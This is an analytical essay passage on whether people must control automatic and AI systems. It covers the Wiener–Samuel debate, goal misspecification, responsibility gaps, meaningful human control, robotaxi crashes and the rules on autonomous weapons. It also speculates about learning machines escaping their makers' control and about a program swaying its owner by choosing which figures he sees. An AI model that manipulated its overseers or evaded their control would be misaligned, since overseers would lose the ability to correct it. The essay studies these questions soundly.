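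London's Docklands Light Railway is about as old, and its trains also drive themselves between stations, but every train carries a member of staff who operates the doors and drives if the automatic system fails. The difference between the two railways shows that technology alone does not determine how many people work on a train. Both railways need staff who can reach a stopped train quickly, because it holds up every train behind it and its passengers may be in a tunnel, whereas a robotaxi's passengers can usually get out and walk.

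### Mindell's prediction

In 2015 David Mindell, a historian and engineer at MIT, predicted that fully driverless cars would not prevail. MIT News' *Robots and us* describes his evidence from 40 years of machines in extreme environments. Astronauts handled the Apollo moon landings, though engineers had expected the spacecraft to land automatically. Submersibles were more useful when they had some communication with people. Airliners could land themselves in some conditions but still needed pilots to manage their systems and catch mistakes.

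Mindell wanted designers to aim for what he called the "perfect five", the middle of Sheridan's ten-level scale, where a person can turn automation on and off as it becomes useful. He told IEEE Spectrum that fully autonomous vehicles would find niches in places like Disney World, college campuses and military bases, where conditions are controlled and change little. He also saw no evidence that removing human judgement would make driving safer.

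He was wrong about the niches, because people ride in cars with no driver in San Francisco and Los Angeles, which are not controlled environments. The evidence on safety has also changed. Over its first 127 million miles without a driver, Waymo recorded 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers had in the same areas. His examples may have misled him partly because a car, unlike a moon lander or an airliner, can usually stop when something goes wrong.

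His best reply is that people have moved out of the car but are still involved. MIT News reported his observation that the most advanced vehicles still had "a driver or pilot somewhere in the network", and a robotaxi service has assistants, hotline staff and recovery crews. The safety record comes from cars that could request human help, so it cannot show how safe they would be without it. Koopman (2026) similarly argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that all robotaxis have remote drivers, whatever the companies call them, and that the safety of the car and the assistant should be judged together.

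This reply is good evidence for the standby claim as of 2026, but it does not show that Mindell's prediction was right. Mindell had in mind an operator who chooses from moment to moment how much to automate, not an assistant who answers a question for a few seconds and then turns to another car. If having anybody "somewhere in the network" were enough to confirm the prediction, a service with only one mechanic would also confirm it.

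A fairer test is whether the number of people on standby keeps falling relative to the number of cars. At the February 2026 ratio, the 20,000 cars that Waymo plans for the end of 2027 would need about 470 assistants on duty. If Waymo runs them with 100 and the cars don't block streets in the next big power cut, most of Mindell's case will have been refuted. Having to add assistants in proportion to its cars would support an important part of his case.

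## The argument that people must set the goals

A robotaxi that never needed an assistant would still need a destination, which its passenger would choose. This suggests an argument for human control that doesn't seem to weaken as machines improve. However capable a machine becomes, it needs a goal, and that goal has to come from somewhere.

The argument has four steps.

1. Every controller needs a target.
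2. If another controller sets that target, the other controller needs a target too.
3. This series has to end.
4. It ends in people.

In a block of flats, for example, a pump controller may get its target from a controller for the hot water temperature. That controller gets its target from a program that weighs the tenants' comfort against the cost of gas. The program needs a figure for how much a degree of discomfort is worth, and the landlord supplies it.

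### Testing the steps

A feedback controller needs a target by definition. But "target" has to cover more than set-points, because an optimiser may have a quantity to maximise or minimise rather than a value to hold.

Setting a target also depends less on calculation higher up the series. An engineer can work out the right flow of hot water from the required temperature and the size of the pipes, so a program can too. No such calculation shows how much a degree of comfort is worth. Once programs calculate all the lower targets, the one figure the landlord sets may govern thousands of loops, so even if the argument succeeds, it may call for very little human work.

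The series doesn't need an end if controllers set one another's targets in a ring, like the two thermostats that each used the other room's temperature as a target. Somebody connected those thermostats, but that person didn't have to choose, or even know, the temperature they would settle at.

A series that does end need not end in people. The human body keeps its temperature at about 37°C by shivering, sweating and changing blood flow to the skin. This target evolved because animals that kept to roughly that temperature left more offspring. No person chose it, and evolution didn't aim at it. Chance can also set a target. In binary, 20 is 10100 and 28 is 11100, so a memory fault that flips one digit can change a thermostat's set-point from 20°C to 28°C, and the thermostat will hold the new temperature just as well as the old one.

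A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that nobody wants a faulty chip to decide how warm the flats are. This reply supports the claim that people ought to set the targets, but the original claim was that only people can set them.

People's goals have sources too. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reported the view of the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that a person is no more or less determinate than a computer. They held that genes program people at birth and that the rest depends on what people take in from life. The landlord's goals also came from elsewhere, so the series can end with the landlord only if it can end with something that got its goals from elsewhere and now acts on them as its own. A machine might meet that condition too.

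### The exchange in *Science*

The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the computer scientist Arthur Samuel argued about this in the journal *Science* in 1960. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. People often took that belief to mean that humans could always interfere with a machine and change its policy. Wiener argued that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations, and that this makes them both effective and dangerous.

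His main evidence was a checkers (draughts) program that Samuel had written at IBM. A game offers about 10⁴⁰ choices, according to Burck, so the program could not search them all. It looked a few moves ahead and used rules of thumb to judge the positions it might reach. Samuel also programmed it to learn by storing past positions with their outcomes and by adjusting how it judged new ones.

Suppose a simplified version of the program scores a position by adding the number of pieces it is ahead, with a weight of 1, to the number of extra moves open to it, with a weight of 0.1. Capturing a piece would leave it with four fewer open moves, for a score of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Another move would capture nothing but gain five open moves, for a score of 0.5, so the program captures the piece. If the program then raises the weight on open moves to 0.3 based on its record of wins and losses, the scores become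 −0.2 and 1.5, and in the same position it makes the other move. The programmer wrote the rule that changed the weight, but did not choose 0.3 and might not have predicted the move.

Wiener wrote that a checkers program like Samuel's could, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, beat the person who had programmed it. He concluded that learning machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. This conclusion is too strong for the example, because Samuel could still stop the program, change its rules or delete it. However, he could no longer foresee its moves. That is harmless in checkers but could be serious where a machine acts faster than people can understand its actions.

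Wiener also described several levels of policy. At the lowest level, a player follows one policy through a game. At the next, the player compares policies using a record of many games, and at a higher level decides how far back in the record to look. Suppose a new chess opening has won 7 of its last 10 games and 40 of its last 100, while an old one has won 5 of its last 10 and 60 of its last 100. The new opening looks better over 10 games and the old one over 100. To choose between 10 and 100, the player could check how well each length has predicted past results, but would then have to decide how far back to check.

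Wiener compared these levels with the logical types of the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who separated classes from classes of classes, and so on upwards, to avoid paradoxes. In one such paradox, a barber shaves all those, and only those, who do not shave themselves, so he shaves himself if and only if he doesn't. Wiener thought that the search for the best policy at every level was similarly futile. The comparison is loose, because choosing how many games to count has no natural stopping point but involves no contradiction. A human player faces the same problem, so it gives no reason to put a person at the top.

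Wiener thought that "for a long time at least" the brain would be better than machines at some level, and that this level might keep moving upwards. Machines with fixed policies already worked well, machines that improved their policies were beginning to appear, and he saw no foreseeable limit to the levels machines could reach. The level did move upwards in chess, where his friends expected a master-strength program within 10 to 25 years and one reached that standard in 1983.

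But all these levels concern how to win. Even a machine at the highest of them would still use rules written by people to sort its past games into wins and losses, so it could move far up Wiener's scale without ever setting a goal.

Samuel's reply appeared on 16 September 1960. In the passages that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces, he wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He held that the intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from those by the programmer's rules. The learnt weight of 0.3 would be subsidiary in this sense, since it serves the programmer's aim of winning.

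Samuel applied the same reasoning to much more capable machines. In Burck's account, he expected programs that would modify their own rules, change how they modified them, and design more powerful machines. He argued that people would still remain in control, because they would have to show machines how to do these things, which would require a still greater understanding. He admitted a possible exception for a machine as complex as the brain, but guessed that the chance of building one was about the same as the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night.

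The claim that people have to show a machine how to proceed is less convincing now that engineers train neural networks on examples. Nobody writes out the rules by which a network recognises a boulder. A defender of Samuel can say that the network's aims still derive from those of the engineers, who choose the examples and the training procedure. But aims that derive from the engineers' in this sense can still lead to results that no engineer intended. Similarly, parents have a large influence on what their child comes to want, but they do not control the child's career thirty years later.

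Samuel added that anyone who disagreed with him must either believe in magic or think that human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines. Newell and Simon came close to accepting the second view. Samuel's reply can therefore persuade only readers who already believe that people originate their goals in a way no machine could.

Samuel did not change his mind. In comments on a 1952 paper of Wiener's, he called Wiener's later fears largely unjustified and objected to "flaying the computer for man's failings" (Samuel, 1981). Yet Wiener had written in that paper that the danger in machines lay in people's own stupidities and shortcomings, not in any independent will. Most of Wiener's 1960 warnings fit that view, since they concern machines that do exactly what somebody told them to do. The two men disagreed less about where a machine's goals come from than about what follows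 from that.

### Origin and authority

Samuel's reply concerns who or what first supplied a goal. Wiener worried more about who can change it now. A person may supply a goal and later be unable to change it, or may be able to change a goal they did not supply.

| | People can change the goal now | People cannot change it now |
|---|---|---|
| People supplied it | A thermostat with a dial | A bank vault's time lock before morning |
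| People did not supply it | A fever, in which the brain raises the body's set-point and paracetamol lowers it | The body temperature of a bear in a remote forest |

The series of targets only concerns where goals come from. If the argument worked, it would show that a person set the first target, perhaps long ago, but not that anyone can still change the goal or needs to. The person who set a target may no longer have authority over it. When a house is sold, for example, authority over the thermostat passes to the buyer, even though the previous owner set it.

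### The bottle factory

A better reason for people to keep authority over the goals is that goals go out of date. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner might build up an enormous stock of bottles he could not sell and go bankrupt before he learnt that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Suppose the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day at 10p each and sells them all at 15p, for a daily profit of £5,000. Demand then falls to 60,000 a day. The controller is still set to maximise output, so each day the factory spends £10,000, takes in £9,000 and puts 40,000 unsold bottles in the warehouse. After 180 days it has lost £180,000 and has 7.2 million unsold bottles. If it had cut production to 60,000 a day, it would have made £540,000 over the same period.

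Nothing in the factory has broken down. Maximum output was the right goal when the owner chose it, because he could sell every bottle. He could have written an exception for falling demand, but not for every change that might make the goal wrong.

Some of Wiener's other examples involve goals that were wrong from the start. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after a factory's machinery kills his son. Wiener also feared that a machine trained on war games might win on points at the cost of national survival. He urged people to make sure the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really wanted and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". He had made a similar point in a 1949 essay for *The New York Times*, which never ran it. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes his prediction that machines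 would do what people ask, and not what they ought to ask. Greater care at the start might prevent mistakes like these, but in the bottle factory somebody has to revise the goal while the system is running.

How soon they must do so depends on how fast the losses grow. If the owner has £90,000 in reserve, he is bankrupt 90 days after demand falls. If he checks sales every month, he loses only about £30,000 before he notices. So this factory needs someone with authority over its goal to check on it about once a month, but doesn't need someone standing by a stop button. A trading program that could lose £90,000 in a minute would need much faster protection, and a person might be too slow to provide it.

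The owner also needs information. Wiener compared the lack of it to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which the muscles work but the patient cannot sense the body's position, and so cannot stand. The owner could have stopped the factory any day, but he had no reason to until he found out about the unsold bottles.

A stock-control program could make this revision by setting each day's output from sales and the number of bottles in the warehouse, with profit as the goal above it. But profit can be a bad goal too. The program might find that dumping waste glass is cheaper than recycling it, or the owner might prefer to retire. Each new rule removes one reason to consult the owner, but rules cannot cover the things he cares about that nobody has written down.

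The computer scientist Stuart Russell has built on Wiener's warning. According to *Toward Ethical AIED* (2022), a paper on AI in education, he questions the basic assumption of AI research that an intelligent machine should maximise its chance of achieving an objective specified in advance. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes machines that are uncertain what people want and learn it from what people do.

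Uncertainty can give such a machine a reason to consult someone. Suppose a program in the bottle factory estimates that a large production run has a 90% chance of being worth £10,000 to the owner and a 10% chance of costing him £50,000. Going ahead is worth an average of

0.9 × 10,000 − 0.1 × 50,000 = £4,000.

If the program asks first and the owner knows the right answer, the run goes ahead only when it is worth £10,000. This raises the average value from £4,000 to £9,000, so asking is worth £5,000, less the trouble of answering.

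If the owner is wrong with probability *e*, the value of asking first is

9,000(1 − *e*) − 5,000*e*.

This falls below £4,000 when *e* is more than about 36%, and the program would then do better without him. By its own calculations, the program would also gain nothing from asking him if it put the probability of one goal at 100%, even if that goal were wrong. This design gives people a role only while they have information about the goal that the machine lacks, and while the machine's uncertainty reflects this.

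### Machines in the upper layers

Machines now do some of the planning that people used to do. For 28 years, people planned the routes of NASA's Mars rovers by choosing waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two drives for which Anthropic's Claude, an AI model, chose the waypoints. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres two days later.

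Claude worked from the same images and data as human planners. It identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and generated a continuous path. It also wrote the rover's commands, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. Engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them. According to Particle.news' *Perseverance Completes First AI-Planned Mars Drives Using Claude*, the engineers also adjusted the plan slightly, and the method cut planning time by about half.

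| Decision | Made by |
|---|---|
| What the mission should study | People |
| Whether to try an AI-planned drive | People |
| Waypoints | Claude |
| Whether the plan was safe to send | Engineers, using the virtual rover |
| Path between waypoints, and wheel movements | The rover |

The model took over a middle layer, and people remained above it and checked its output. Two drives are too few to show how often such plans would fail. Vandi Verma, a roboticist on the team, expects similar tools to help with drives of several kilometres and to pick out interesting surface features for the scientists. Picking out features comes closer to setting goals, because it affects what the scientists consider studying.

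Software development is further along. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

This figure shows that people still do a lot of work on the code, but it is a poor measure of who sets the goals. "Steering" might mean correcting a small mistake or deciding that a whole feature is not worth building. A change that needed no steering may still have served a goal that someone set the week before. People could steer only 1% of changes and still set the goals, if in those changes they decided what all the others were for.

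Google DeepMind also reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that in late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities. Here the term means that AI systems help scientists design, train, debug and improve their successors. The two statements differ in emphasis, but neither describes an AI system deciding what the lab should build. Samuel had expected machines to help design better machines, with people still in charge.

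Language models are better at supervising a robot's controller than at moving its joints, so progress has not gone steadily from the bottom layer upwards in the way Wiener's picture might suggest.

### Who would judge a machine's goals

People may soon do little of the work of deriving lower goals from higher ones, because that work is technical and better programs can do more of it. But someone has to judge whether a machine's revisions to the highest goals are acceptable.

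Suppose a program proposes changes to the bottle factory's goals for a year, and the owner decides whether to accept each one. He accepts 95 of its 100 proposals. This acceptance rate is not enough reason to let the program decide from then on, because it doesn't show how much harm the other five would have done. If one of them would have bankrupted him, it matters more than the 95 he accepted.

The program may also have influenced the owner's decisions. Wiener thought that complete obedience and complete intelligence do not go together, and that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master. If the program chooses which figures the owner sees, his agreement with it may result as much from that selection as from the quality of its decisions.

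A good record can also go out of date, because the owner may want something different next year. He then has the same difficulty as the chess player deciding how many old games to count. Wiener thought that scientists faced a similar task, since even those who believe that science serves the ends they care about have to keep re-examining that belief.

A program that revises the factory's purpose cannot use its own standard to show that the revision is right, since the original factory would have passed any test that counted bottles. A second program could judge the first, but it would need a standard too, which leads to a series of judges like the earlier series of targets. There is a better reason for this series to end with people. Measurements can show whether a program has calculated the flow of hot water correctly, but the standard for a new purpose is what the people the factory serves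 would accept on reflection, and a program can at best predict that.

This reason is moral rather than technical, and it would apply even to a machine that predicted people's wishes almost perfectly, because people could still change their minds. It assumes that the machine is there to serve people but does not specify which people. For example, the owner may be happy to run the furnaces all night when his neighbours are not.

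People may always need authority over the highest goals but may not need to use it often. For the bottle factory, a monthly review could be enough, or perhaps a yearly one if the program does well. The argument supports the life-cycle claim, since changing a system's goals is part of changing the system. It supports the override claim only where a wrong goal could do serious harm before the next review and a person could act in time.

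However, the owner has to actually review the proposals. Asked in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might someday get the upper hand, Wiener replied that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". If an owner approves a hundred proposals without reading them, the program is setting the goals, even though the owner still has the authority to refuse.

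## The argument that people must answer for the outcome

Suppose one of the hundred proposals the factory owner approved without reading speeds up a conveyor belt, and the belt crushes a worker's hand. The owner did not know about the change, but few people would accept that as an excuse, because he had the authority to refuse the proposal. Another argument for human control starts from this reaction and does not depend on people being better than machines at the task.

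1. When an automatic system does serious harm, someone must answer for it.
2. A machine cannot answer for anything.
3. A person can fairly answer only for what they control.
4. So a person must control every automatic system that could do serious harm.

Diplomats and campaigners apply this argument mostly to weapons. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), states that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty, links accountability to control in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), saying that meaningful accountability "can only be possible if there is meaningful human control".

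The conclusion does not quite follow, because leaving a dangerous system switched off when nobody can control it would satisfy the premises just as well. The argument is therefore about which systems people ought to run, not what machines can do. The premises also do not specify when the person must have control, which matters a good deal.

### What answering involves

Answering for a harm can mean explaining it, paying for it, taking the blame, or making sure it does not happen again. After a boiler explosion, an engineer may explain the cause, an insurer may pay the victims, a manager who skipped an inspection may take the blame, and the manufacturer may change the valve.

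Some serious harms are nobody's fault, such as when lightning brings down a healthy tree on a parked car. A machine differs from lightning because somebody chose to run it and usually gains from it, so it is reasonable to expect somebody to explain, pay and put things right. Somebody can have these duties without being to blame. If a pacemaker stops because of a flaw that no test could have found at the time, its maker owes the family an explanation and perhaps money, but may have done nothing wrong.

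Machines can already provide part of the explanation, since a robotaxi's logs may be a better record of a crash than any witness's account. A law could even let a robot own money. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", liable for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and the Commission did not propose it. Any compensation would have had to come from the robot's owner or maker, so the main effect might have been to limit what they owed. Courts fine companies, but a company acts through people who can lose money or their jobs. Nobody has shown that a fine or a prison sentence would be a loss to any present machine.

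### The responsibility gap

The premise about control is the hardest to assess. The philosopher Andreas Matthias relied on it in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is about machines that learn. People normally hold a manufacturer or operator responsible because that person can predict and control what the machine does. But a machine that changes its own rules, as the checkers program did when it raised a weight from 0.1 to 0.3, may do things that neither of them could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a *responsibility gap*, meaning harms for which nobody is responsible in the traditional sense.

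However, a company can foresee a rate of harm without foreseeing any particular case. Suppose it tests its learning delivery robots over a million kilometres and they injure nobody. If the true rate were three injuries per million kilometres, the chance of seeing none would be e⁻³, or about 5%, so the company can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But if the robots then travel ten million kilometres a year, the tests have not ruled out a rate of nearly 30 injuries a year. Anyone the robots injure can fairly ask why the company released them knowing how little its tests had shown, even though it could not have known whom they would injure or how.

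So Matthias's gap is real but narrower than he thought. It remains where a company tested thoroughly, took every reasonable precaution and still hurt someone. Surgeons and drug makers face the same situation, and most people accept that a careful surgeon may lose a patient without deserving blame. But a company that could have made its machine predictable and chose not to can be blamed for that choice.

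### Meaningful human control

Campaigners popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in debates about weapons from about 2013, mostly without defining it. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control an action if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. Applying the theory to machines gives two conditions for meaningful human control.

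- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

A person can be in the loop without meeting either condition. If a soldier fires whenever a screen turns red, without knowing why it turns red, the weapon cannot fire without the soldier but does not respond to the soldier's reasons. Both conditions are matters of degree, because no system responds to every relevant reason and nobody understands all of a system's effects.

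### A robotaxi crash

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked but ran over her. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a minor crash, but everyone at Cruise would have had an overwhelming reason to keep the car still while somebody might be underneath it. The car did not respond to that reason, so tracking failed. Tracing is harder to judge from outside. It required someone at Cruise to understand that the software could misread a collision this way and what could happen as a result. If nobody did, the company was at fault for putting the car on the road without such a person.

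Cruise then changed the software in all 950 of its cars so that they would stay where they were after a similar crash. This update improved tracking through design alone. A remote employee with a stop button would have had only seconds to realise where the pedestrian was.

The company and its managers also had to answer for what happened, and this did not depend on finding a person who had been controlling the car. California suspended the company's driverless permits, its chief executive resigned, and the company paid penalties for omitting the dragging from reports to federal regulators.

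### An autonomous weapon

The two conditions can be harder to meet in war. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a time and then goes back to carrying civilians. Suppose a commander sends an armed drone, which can search for up to 12 hours, to find and destroy that bus. The drone recognises the bus perfectly but cannot detect who is on board.

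If there is a 10% chance each hour that the bus returns to civilian use, the probability that it is still carrying troops is 90% after one hour and 0.9¹², or about 28%, after twelve. A strike in the twelfth hour would follow the commander's order, but the reason for the order would probably no longer hold. A one-hour limit on the search would greatly improve tracking without requiring anyone to watch the flight. So would the ICRC's proposal to restrict such weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because these do not switch to civilian use during a search.

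Tracing requires the commander to know that the drone cannot tell soldiers from schoolchildren through the side of a bus. Such limits are harder to know when a weapon is part of a network. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the sensor that finds a target, the program that confirms it and the weapon that fires may change with the circumstances. The Carnegie Council essay on the human "on the loop" argues that no single person can understand and oversee all the parts of such a system. But tracing does not require the commander to understand every part. The commander needs to know what the whole system is likely to do, and realistic tests can provide much of this knowledge. If tests cannot provide it, the condition is not met and the commander should not use the weapon.

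An enemy may also tamper with the system. In a June letter to the US Department of Defense, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department would prevent adversaries from manipulating autonomous weapons to cause friendly fire or harm civilians. The enemy would deserve most of the blame for such an attack, but the people who fielded a weapon that was easy to fool would have to answer for that decision.

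In both examples, people can meet the conditions in advance, through design, testing, limits on use and a regulator's power to withdraw a permit. This supports a moral version of the life-cycle claim, since people who understand the system must design, limit and correct it. It supports the override claim only where a relevant fact may change during operation, the machine cannot detect the change, and a person could learn of it and act in time. For example, a commander could hear by radio that the troops have left the bus, so a 12-hour drone should have a recall signal. A recall signal would achieve little for a missile that lands 20 seconds after launch. The argument supports the standby claim even less, because a machine cannot call a person to correct a mistake it has not detected.

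### Paying without control

*Strict liability* is a legal rule that makes someone pay for harm even if nobody proves them at fault. In English law, the keeper of a tiger is generally liable if it escapes and injures someone, even if the cage was well built.

The same approach works for machines. Under a 2018 British law, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim, even though it never controlled the car. It can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, extends liability for defective products to software. Victims must show that the product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. The premise that people can fairly answer only for what they control is therefore false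 when answering means paying compensation.

Strict liability also gives companies a reason to prevent harm. Suppose a company's fleet injures ten people a year, and the company pays an average of £200,000 for each injury. A better sensor would prevent four of the injuries and save £800,000 a year. If the sensor costs £500,000 a year, the company gains by fitting it, and no court has to decide whether leaving it out would have been negligent. If it costs £1 million a year, the company does better to leave it out and pay the victims. If that is unacceptable, a safety rule is needed, because liability alone will not change the company's decision.

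A defender of the argument can reply that victims want more than payment, and that punishing people for what they could not control is unjust. Both points are right, and they matter most in war. A state owes reparation for unlawful acts by its forces whatever weapon they used, but a war crime usually requires a person with intent and knowledge. If a weapon kills civilians in a way that nobody intended or foresaw, it may be impossible to convict anyone, even if the state has to pay. A Reuters report carried by ThePrint quotes Robert in den Bosch, the chair of the UN expert group, on this dispute, in which some governments want new rules to close supposed accountability gaps, while Russia and the United States hold that existing law is enough.

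### The person who takes the blame

Putting a person nominally in control can make accountability worse. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in a 2019 paper on the idea, used the term *moral crumple zone* for a human operator who had only limited control but takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Much of the public criticism fell on the pilots.

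A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 partly fits her description. An Uber test car was driving itself when it killed Elaine Herzberg, who was wheeling a bicycle across a road. Federal investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. They also found that Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, that the car's factory-fitted emergency braking did not work while Uber's software was driving, and that Uber supervised its drivers poorly. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

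She could have braked if she had been watching the road, so some of the blame was fair. But the managers and engineers had more influence over how likely such a crash was, and they had months to think about it. People who supervise machines that seldom fail tend to miss the failures, so a company should answer for choosing to rely on one person's attention for hours at a time.

The argument depends on the premise that people can fairly answer only for what they control. If so, a company does not fill the responsibility gap by employing a supervisor who cannot prevent the harm. The Carnegie Council essay recommends involving experts from several fields throughout a system's life, and predicts that this would do far more good than any person on the loop.

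### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) comes closest to requiring an override. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring and AI used as a safety component in the electricity supply. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, guard against relying on it too much, and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. The article does not generally require them to approve each output, but when a system identifies people at a distance by their faces or other features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with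 some exemptions for police and border authorities.

The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026 for most listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Even then, Article 14 would not directly govern either of the examples above. The Act excludes military systems, and cars come under separate EU vehicle rules. The Commission has to take Article 14 into account only when it adds to those rules.

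US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (25 January 2023) requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further human input. If the weapon cannot keep to the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must break off the attack or get an operator's input before continuing. Operators must have controls they can readily understand and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use. The United States has explained at UN talks that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that human judgement over the use of force does not require manual control of the weapon.

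This text may change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, of 5 June 2026, ordered an update within 90 days, or by 3 September. The government had not published one by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

The UN experts work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, their chair asked them whether people always need direct control while a weapon selects and attacks a target, or whether indirect control beforehand can be enough. The draft of December 2025 leaned towards accepting indirect control. Under its proposals, states would limit the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks, and prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without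 human intervention. People would also be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" the weapon would be able to deactivate or destroy itself. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that deactivates itself on a timer could comply even if it had no recall signal.

The group adopted a weaker report on 4 September 2026. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia had forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement for people to review targets chosen by AI. A smaller change in wording may also matter. Three days before the adoption, the Human Rights Watch statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye quoted the final text as "control and human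 judgment", which leaves open whether a machine could supply the control. Türkiye added that nobody should read the text as requiring constant direct human control.

At the convention's review conference in November, the majority wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that in the early hours of the last day, "negotiate" was changed to "elaborate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was removed. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and that states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

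| Rule | What a person must be able to do | Must someone be able to stop the system while it runs? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Understand and monitor the system, reject its output and halt it | Yes, as far as appropriate and proportionate | Passed, with its start postponed to December 2027 or later |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, and turn functions on and off | Not in every case | Department policy, with an update ordered |
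| UN draft of December 2025 | Assess the law, anticipate and limit the effects, and intervene before the mission changes significantly | No, if the weapon can deactivate itself | Replaced |
| UN report of September 2026 | Exercise "control and human judgment" | Not constantly, as Türkiye reads it | Not binding |

Only Article 14 resembles the override claim, but its qualification could excuse systems too fast for anyone to stop. The military texts mostly require people to act before the weapon attacks, which is a defensible way to meet the tracking and tracing conditions as long as the limits are tight and somebody understands them.

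The governments disagree more about who defines human control than about whether people should have it. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose its forms and methods. If each state sets its own standard, though, the victims of a strike have no agreed way to show that control was missing.

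## Whether people can supervise automatic systems, and when machines should overrule them

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act depends on an overseer being able to notice when a system goes wrong and stop it. A stop button is easy to fit, but the overseer has to see that something is wrong, work out what it is and act before the harm happens. Automation can make each of these steps harder.

Bainbridge gave several reasons why people have trouble supervising automatic systems. People cannot stay attentive to a screen where almost nothing happens. Skills fade without use, especially the feel for how strongly to act and when. Someone who has only been watching also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see what the process was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency has to act immediately on very little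 information.

Companies often install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. Bainbridge's most basic objection is that a person therefore cannot check each decision as the computer makes it. She called such checking "an impossible task", which goes a little too far, because recognising a bad answer can be easier than finding a good one. A driver who could not have planned the quickest route through a strange city can still see that a suggested route ends in a river. But this helps only if the mistake is visible before it does harm.

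Wiener had already raised the problem of speed in 1960. He thought that people might eventually be able to understand anything a machine did, but perhaps long after it had finished. Because human action is slow, he wrote, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". A supervisor can prevent a harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm.

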